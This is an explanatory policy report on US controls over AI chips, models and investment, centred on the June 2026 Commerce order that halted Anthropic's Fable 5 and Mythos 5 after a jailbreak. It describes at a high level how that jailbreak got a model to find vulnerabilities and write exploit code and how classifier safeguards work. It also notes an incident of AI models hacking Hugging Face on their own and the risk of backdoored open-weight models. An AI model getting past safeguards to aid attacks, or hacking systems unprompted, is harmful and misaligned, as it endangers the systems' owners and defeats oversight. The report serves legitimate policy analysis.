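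The American advantage in compute has not produced a similar advantage in models. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to about 3 points by 2026, although the controls were in force throughout. Chinese companies may have made up for weaker hardware with smuggled chips, better algorithms or distillation from American models. The controls did not preserve a large lead, but they may still have had some effect, since nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

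Compute also determines how much a country can do with a model it already has. If two countries have equally good AI agents, the one with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many of them, for instance on weapons research or cyber defence. Rankings of the best models don't measure this difference. The controls may matter most by limiting how many agents a country can run, especially if agents come to do much of the research.

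### Buying time or speeding up self-reliance

Defenders of chip controls usually claim only that the controls delay China. American Action Forum compares them with the Cold War controls that the United States and its allies coordinated through CoCom, which slowed the Soviet bloc's access to technology without preventing it. The best evidence that today's controls have some effect is that Chinese companies rent servers in Malaysia and risk buying chips through front companies. They would have little reason to do either if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as the restricted ones.

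Critics of chip controls cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's models in January 2025 at far lower cost. Phenomenal World describes the result as a catch-22. If DeepSeek didn't use banned chips, then good AI doesn't require them, and if it obtained them illegally, as a House committee concluded, then the ban failed. The argument works against the claim that controls would stop China, but it is much weaker against the claim that they would slow it down, because a company can build one excellent model with limited hardware and still be slower to build the next, or unable to serve as many users.

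A more worrying objection is that controls help Huawei by giving it a protected market. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have little reason to buy worse ones, and Huawei needs revenue from customers to improve its chips. But China began pushing hard for self-sufficiency after 2017, well before the October 2022 controls, and its government turned down the H20 when Washington offered it. That suggests the controls sped up a policy China would have pursued anyway. It also weakens Huang's argument for selling, since China's government does not intend to stay dependent on American chips.

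The restrictions cost some American companies more than others. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks there have put loans for related data centres on hold. Because demand is high, other buyers will take some of these chips, so the lasting loss is probably smaller than that figure. American companies could lose more if foreign customers switch to suppliers that Washington cannot control. China can also retaliate, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths and other minerals that chip and weapons makers need.

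The value of a delay depends on how a government uses it. An extra six months would be too short to turn a lead in AI into a military one if new forces take three years to equip, but it could give developers time for safety work or diplomats time to negotiate. The same controls may also make an eventual agreement harder to enforce by pushing China to make its own chips. Inspectors could track chips fairly easily while nearly all of them come from a few American designers and Taiwanese factories. Once China produces chips in large numbers, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

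## Restricting who may use the models

A country that cannot buy enough chips can still use AI models that run on other people's chips. Using an American model from Seoul or São Paulo requires only an account and an internet connection. In June 2026, the US government used export law to cut off that kind of access for the first time.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might therefore gain abilities meant for those partners.

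A researcher at Amazon found a way past some of them, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed "an individually-validated license" to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners inside the United States, except permanent residents.

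Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The order went much further than that reason required, because it made a nurse in Britain get the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" that officials who favoured selling advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

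### Two accounts of the danger

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials issued the order only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a handful of minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

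Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order did not keep foreign intelligence services from anything Amazon's technique would have given them, because they could get the same results from other models.

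Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but others with the same report and models could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Reuters quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had also tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, says Britain had reviewed it too. The government never published evidence for its more serious view.

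Anthropic's tests covered only what Amazon's technique had already produced. Officials could still have reasonably worried that an intelligence service might develop that technique into a broader one. How likely that was depends on how the safeguards work.

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some ordinary requests to look for bugs in code. A minor jailbreak gets past the block on requests in that margin, a narrow but harmful one obtains a particular dangerous answer, and a universal one obtains a whole class of dangerous answers. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also conceded that making any model fully resistant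 is probably impossible, so a policy of recalling models whenever they are jailbroken would soon remove all of them.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Commerce loosened the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Allied governments and companies that had used the model for cyber defence remained cut off. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that some of Anthropic's partners, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close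 to China.

On June 30, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
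- It will report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly.
- It will provide researchers and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- It will help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Only the new classifier dealt directly with the flaw that had prompted the order. The commitments gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's releases, a role it had lacked the legal power to demand. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick did not set out a test that another company could apply to its own model.

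Anthropic has since proposed such a test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The test would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score near the bottom on added ability. The test would give companies and officials common terms for such a dispute, but they could still disagree about the scores.

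Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Commerce for its criteria in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had tested all the models against one standard, and who would decide when to restore access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that American developers can now lose a flagship product under criteria the public has never seen.

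### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. BIS does not have to publish a rule or ask for comments first. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The method is fast, but because the letters are private, other companies cannot learn from them what they may do.

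One of the two legal powers the letter cited comes from BIS's own export regulations, which let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce used this power to restrict people of every nationality. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern.

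The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The four House members asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and notified the public, which they understood the act to require.

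Both powers apply only to exports and similar transfers, so Commerce also needed to show that letting someone use a model counts as one. When a person in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's computers and only the answer crosses the border. For a foreigner inside the United States, the government must rely on the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a stretch to treat each exchange as a release.

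BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing support that view. So does the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, because it would have been unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access. Even the November rule on foreign data centres applies to the chips, not to customers' use of them.

The Commerce Department's best argument may be based on distillation, which means copying a model's abilities from its answers. If users can do this, giving them access to the model could count as releasing the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of using distillation.

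Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. The deemed export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to make something a release. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier for AI companies than reverse engineering is for engineers. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so limiting how many each customer may ask would address it more directly than banning foreign users, such as a Canadian who asks ten questions a day.

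Commerce could also argue that some answers are controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include a working plan for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible for dangerous answers. The argument does not easily justify a ban on all answers, most of which have nothing to do with weapons, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is disputed. The letter also restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

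A broad definition of "release" could work against the government. Export regulations exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated. If giving people access to Fable 5 counts as releasing it, Anthropic could argue that it had already released the model to hundreds of millions of people and that the exemption applies. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

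On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that no statute gave Commerce this power, and it cited the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

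So no judge has ruled on the order, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another company. That company would have to obey or risk criminal penalties while it waited for a court to rule. Most lawsuits take far longer than 18 days, so the government could repeatedly impose short restrictions and lift them before anyone won a ruling.

### The earlier control on model weights

The government had a better legal basis for restricting weights, because sending them abroad transfers the technology itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about two and a half times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The category excluded published weights.

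The Trump administration dropped enforcement two days before companies had to comply, but the category formally remained in force until November 2026. At the time of the June order, the government was therefore controlling the answers from two models but not enforcing its only control on the weights of frontier models in general.

Even if enforced, a control on weights would not have affected Fable's ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected companies that wanted to run their models in foreign data centres, and foreign employees who worked with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that restricting those employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix dangerous flaws. A licence requirement also does not stop spies, because they would ignore it. Protection against theft depends on how well the developer secures its computers.

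### Executive Order 14409 and staged release

On June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which takes a voluntary approach to the same danger. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out or prevent cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and later the public, get the model, and it can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for its review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

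Staged release is meant to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find serious flaws in software that hospitals use, the software's makers can repair them before criminals get the same model. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for flaws and distribute repairs. The head start helps little if hospitals do not install the repairs before general release. Staged release can also leave out small companies and foreign organisations that run the same software but are not on the list of partners.

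The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A separate Just Security article argues that it could not lawfully have done so without a statute to support it. The Congressional Research Service sees several gaps in a voluntary scheme: a major developer might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing details of advanced models and their flaws on federal computers would also give hackers an attractive target.

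By the end of June, the scheme no longer looked entirely voluntary. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" taken at the government's request. Axios reported that OpenAI had also said the government's reviews were not sustainable. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive order has created a licensing system in practice, because the government can now delay releases it dislikes.

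OpenAI had good reason to agree, because Commerce had just shut down the models of a competitor, Anthropic. But Anthropic had also cooperated with the government's tests, and that had not protected it. A voluntary scheme works best when companies that take part can expect better treatment than those that don't.

The administration has since finished the framework but kept it secret. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4 and said it had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August. By then, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the administration to publish it. Most open-source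 AI developers had not seen a preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

A company that knew the tests could train its model to get the desired result, and the questions might help hackers, so there is good reason to keep the tests secret. These concerns do not apply to the procedure, such as who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal. If the procedure is secret, large companies that know it can plan their releases around it, while a new competitor cannot. In mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). The answers directly affect allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

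### Models that nobody can switch off

Anthropic could obey Lutnick's order within hours because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers that it or its cloud suppliers controlled. A developer could not recall an open-weight model from everyone who had already downloaded it, even if ordered to. Reddie gives this as the reason the Diffusion Rule exempted published weights.

Open-weight models also limit how much time the United States can gain by restricting closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If that gap holds, keeping every foreign hacker away from a new American model would delay them by about half a year, after which they could download something similar. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading. A delay of half a year is still useful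 if defenders spend it repairing their systems, but 18 days would help them much less.

Some American politicians also want to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and they choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the work. The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models as an alternative.

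A Chinese model running on an American company's own computers poses different risks from a Chinese chatbot. It does not need to send data to China, and nobody in Beijing can switch it off. But its developer could have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code for a particular kind of customer. Testers might miss this because they cannot try every possible request. American companies could also come to depend on new versions that the developer might stop publishing.

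These dangers are a good reason to keep such models out of weapons programmes and power stations, but a weaker one to keep them out of a food delivery app. The government can make this distinction through a procurement rule, since it may decide what its own contractors use. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a contractor might buy a programming tool without knowing which model it uses, and a supplier can adapt a Chinese model and rename it. The government would have to require every supplier to disclose where its models came from.

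The June order made the chairmen's task more difficult. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, while one that had downloaded a Chinese model was unaffected. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, warns that each unpredictable interruption pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Better American open-weight models would give them another fallback, but Washington could not withdraw those either, and Chinese intelligence services could download them.

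| Restriction | What it covers | Who has to change their behaviour | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights category in the AI Diffusion Rule | Unpublished weights of the largest models | Developers sending weights abroad or giving foreign staff access | Never enforced, abolished in November |
| Lutnick's letter of June 12 | All foreign use of two named models | Anthropic | Withdrawn without a court ruling |
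| Executive Order 14409 | New models with advanced cyber abilities | Developers that choose to take part | In force, with a secret framework |
| House chairmen's proposal | Chinese open-weight models | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Recommendation only |

### Emergency powers or a review body

Some lawmakers want Congress to give the government clear authority to act even faster. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. More proposals followed in California and Congress in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need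 Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such plans assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, without settling what evidence would be enough.

The government most needs to act quickly when harm spreads fast and nobody can reverse it. If a model were giving people working instructions for a biological weapon, a month of hearings would take far too long. Days before the June order, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model with unacceptable risks, provided outsiders had assessed it and the law guarded against political favouritism.

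Rasser thinks Congress should create a permanent AI security agency and give it a narrow emergency power. The agency would normally review frontier models for 30 days before release and publish written findings. If someone reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim, could then issue a temporary order, and would have to justify that order in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed the deadline, and companies could go to court. The remedy would depend on the danger:

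- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to fix the flaw and watch for misuse.
- If the model gave moderate help to attackers, the developer would have to limit access and keep better records of use.
- If users could get past the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency would restrict the model until the developer had fixed the problem.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

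Under this scheme, the response would have been a repair while Fable 5 stayed available if Anthropic's account of June was correct, or a temporary restriction if Sacks's was. The agency would first have had to find out which account was correct, which nobody independent did before the shutdown.

Critics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in 72 hours when developers test their own for months. Rasser answers that the agency would only have to check one specific claim against its results from the earlier review. That seems realistic for a case like Amazon's, in which the evidence was a few prompts and answers, and testers could try the prompts on other models. It is less realistic for a claim that a model is secretly deceiving its developer, which researchers may be unable to settle even in months.

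A 72-hour check can also take too long. Whether the government should shut a model down before checking the claim depends on how often alarms are real and how bad the harm would be. If one alarm in 20 is real, an immediate shutdown is justified only when each day of exposure to a real threat does at least 19 times as much harm as each day of needless shutdown. A model that helps criminals find common software flaws may not meet that test, especially if other models can do the same, but a model that helps someone start a pandemic easily would. Congress could allow immediate shutdowns for a short list of dangers that clearly meet the test and require the 72-hour check for everything else.

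Another objection is that AI companies would gain influence over the agency. Rasser replies that a competitor already had too much influence in June, when Jassy took his company's findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the government acted without independent checks. To limit such influence, Rasser proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, several competing outside evaluators, public findings and funding from taxes instead of industry fees. These measures would help, but a permanent agency would also give companies a lasting target for lobbying. Large developers would also have an advantage over small competitors that could not afford the reviews.

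The agency would need many more people than the government now has for this work. Rasser wants to build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has carried out more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff. It has received a total of about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. If five companies each submitted six models a year for a 30-day review, the agency would have two or three reviews under way at any time, in addition to any emergencies.

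Rasser hopes allies would accept the agency's findings instead of conducting their own reviews, and a government buying American AI models would see a certificate as a reason to trust them. An ally would learn more about the models it depends on, but it would still have no say in an American decision to withdraw one, unless Congress also limited the US government's power to cut off friendly countries.

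## Restricting investment

A foreign company that cannot get access to an AI developer's technology might try to buy part of the developer instead. Even a small stake can come with a board seat, which lets the shareholder learn about the next model before the public does, help choose the chief executive and influence which customers the company serves. Investors also pass knowledge to the companies they fund. An American fund that backs a start-up in Beijing brings advice and contacts as well as money, and its reputation attracts other investors.

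Governments therefore treat some investment as a security matter. They screen foreigners who want to buy into domestic companies (inward investment), and a few now restrict what their own citizens may finance abroad (outward investment).

### How the United States screens foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies. The buyer and the company usually file a notice. The committee then has 45 days to review the deal and another 45 to investigate if it still has doubts. It asks whether the buyer has the intention and ability to do harm, what weakness the purchase would let the buyer exploit, and how bad the consequences would be.

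The committee can clear the deal or set conditions, such as keeping the buyer's staff away from source code. If conditions don't seem enough, it refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can formally block a deal, but presidents rarely do so because most companies change or abandon a deal once they learn that the committee objects.

Until 2018, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review only deals that gave a foreigner control, so a Chinese investor could buy a tenth of an AI company and sit in on its board meetings without review. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended the committee's power to minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee can review such a stake if it gives the investor a seat at board meetings, access to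 nonpublic technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data.

The act also made some filings compulsory, mainly for technology that would need an export licence and for investors in which a foreign government has a large share. A chatbot company with health data on more than a million people can come under the act because of that data, even if export rules don't cover its software.

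A deal involving Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, shows what such a review can and cannot cover. In 2024, G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose ties to China had long worried American officials, agreed to buy $335 million worth of Cerebras shares. The two companies filed a notice with CFIUS, then changed the deal so that G42 would get only non-voting shares, which they argued were outside the committee's power. The open case delayed Cerebras's initial public offering. At the end of March 2025, Cerebras announced that the committee had cleared the deal.

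CFIUS does not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change to non-voting shares mattered. The change removed G42's formal influence, but G42 also provided 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. A customer that important can influence a company without owning any shares, and investment screening does not cover that kind of dependence.

### American money in Chinese AI

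In August 2023, President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. The resulting rule, the US Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), took effect on January 2, 2025. It explains that American investors often bring "intangible benefits" such as higher standing, help with management, access to talent and markets, and easier access to further finance.

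Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is barred, notifiable or free of restrictions, because the Treasury does not approve deals one by one as CFIUS does. They are responsible for facts that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, and they must report a notifiable deal within 30 days of completing it. The civil penalty for a violation can reach twice the value of the deal, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell.

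Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed a much stricter rule to implement the act. The new rule would bar investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The Treasury set a deadline of December 7 for comments and must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027. The 2025 rule stays in force until then, and the new one would not apply to past deals, according to Wiley Rein's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

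| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI made only or deliberately for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Barred | Barred |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Barred | Barred |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Barred | Barred |
| AI designed so that armies or intelligence services could use it, among others | Notifiable | Barred |
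| AI for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Notifiable | Barred |
| AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notifiable | Barred |
| Any other AI | No restriction | Barred |

The current rule also bars an otherwise notifiable deal if the Chinese company is on certain US blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List.

Suppose a venture fund in San Francisco pays $8 million for a tenth of a private start-up in Hangzhou that sells a chatbot to law firms. The start-up trained a model with 20 billion parameters (its weights) on 5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

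6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ operations

This total lies between 10²³ and 10²⁵, so the fund may invest but has to notify the Treasury. If the start-up had used ten times the parameters and four times the text, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁵ and the deal would be illegal. If the start-up later sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, the fund could buy them there without telling anyone, because the rule exempts publicly traded shares that carry no special rights. Under the proposed rule, the original $8 million deal would be illegal whatever the size of the model.

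The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the current thresholds. DeepSeek built its R1 model on an earlier one, DeepSeek-V3, which used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which the ban begins. Unless DeepSeek was on a blacklist or intended a military use, an American fund could therefore have bought a stake in it and would only have had to report the purchase, even though DeepSeek's model roughly matched OpenAI's.

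Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the US Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. But the proposed ban would cover much that has little to do with security. According to Rhodium, an AI system would include anything that runs on a model, from agents to industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. In 2024, the Treasury considered and rejected a ban on the whole sector because it estimated that the economic impact would be "significantly greater" and wanted to spare purely commercial AI. A more precise rule might have kept the exemption for small, harmless systems and lowered the training threshold for the ban to, say, 10²⁴ operations.

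The proposal also adds Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered, and biotechnology to the sectors. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exempt purchases of listed shares.

### Meta, Manus and the Chinese government

Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own, faced investment controls in both the United States and China. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In spring 2025, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, which then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way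 around American limits on investing in Chinese AI.

The Treasury examined Benchmark's investment but struggled to justify its review, according to Rhodium Group. Manus relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and the American rule treats such a company as a developer only if it substantially modifies the model. Manus may therefore have been outside the rule even before it moved. The proposed rule would close both gaps by explicitly covering agent software and by treating a company as Chinese, wherever it is registered, if its main business activities are in China or a Chinese person can direct its management.

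At the end of December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials opened an investigation almost immediately. On April 27, 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered both sides to undo it. *Manus：将恢复以独立公司的形式运营* (2026), from the technology news site 快科技, calls this the first time China had publicly stopped a foreign takeover in AI under its current review rules, and reports that officials found national security risks that no conditions could remove. Officials did not publicly say what those risks were. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

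Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data that some users had created since the purchase. Its founders regained control, but its future ownership was still unsettled in September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

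An order like this can return shares and separate computer systems, but Meta's engineers keep what they learned about Manus in the months before the companies separated. A government that mainly fears losing know-how therefore has to stop a deal before it closes.

Singapore did not defend Manus's right to leave China. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) quotes no objection from the Singaporean government. Chee Hong Tat, Singapore's national development minister, said that the home country decides, on national security grounds, whether a technology company may relocate. This makes moving to Singapore much less valuable to Chinese founders as protection from Beijing.

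China has since gone further. New regulations on Chinese investment abroad took effect on July 1 (Cheng, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*, 2026). In November, the office that had stopped the Manus deal barred SoftBank, a Japanese company, from buying the Chinese robotics business of ABB, a Swiss one (EconoTimes, *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China*, 2026). Neither company is American, so the policy seems to be about keeping technology in China as well as rivalry with Washington.

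Older rules limit foreign ownership in much of China's internet sector. Many online services need a telecommunications licence, and outside certain pilot areas foreigners may usually own no more than half of a company that holds one. Chinese technology companies have long got around this by selling foreigners shares in an offshore company that controls the Chinese business through contracts. These investors have weak legal rights if the government objects to the arrangement.

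### Other countries, and money from the Gulf

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including some kinds of AI. The government can also review smaller stakes and transfers of technology. The first deal it blocked under the act would have licensed vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Chinese company. The deal involved no shares, which suggests that ministers cared more about the knowledge than about ownership.

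Japan set a much lower threshold in 2020, requiring foreigners to notify the government before buying 1 percent or more of a listed company in a sensitive sector. Many are exempt if they stay off the board and do not seek secret technology. In the European Union, each member state decides whether to block a deal, but EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 that all members must screen investment in a common list of fields that includes AI. For outward investment, the European Commission has only asked members to review what their companies have been financing.

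These regimes differ in detail, but like the American one they cover access and influence as well as ownership. Gulf investment tests whether the United States applies that principle evenly. MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, has put money into OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. The chairman of MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and chairs G42. The United States would be very unlikely to accept an investor whose chairman held the same government post in China.

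There are reasons to treat the two differently. The Emirates are an American partner with no prospect of overtaking the United States in AI, the shareholdings are small, and G42 says it has sold its investments in China. But Gulf governments are not democracies, and they have their own interests. In a 2025 memo to staff, Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged that taking Gulf money would enrich authoritarian leaders, and he expected the hope of further investment to give those leaders some soft power over the company. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars a year may hesitate to offend an investor who could supply them, even one with no vote. American screening seems to depend more on who the investor's allies are than on whether the investor could gain influence.

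### What happened to the money

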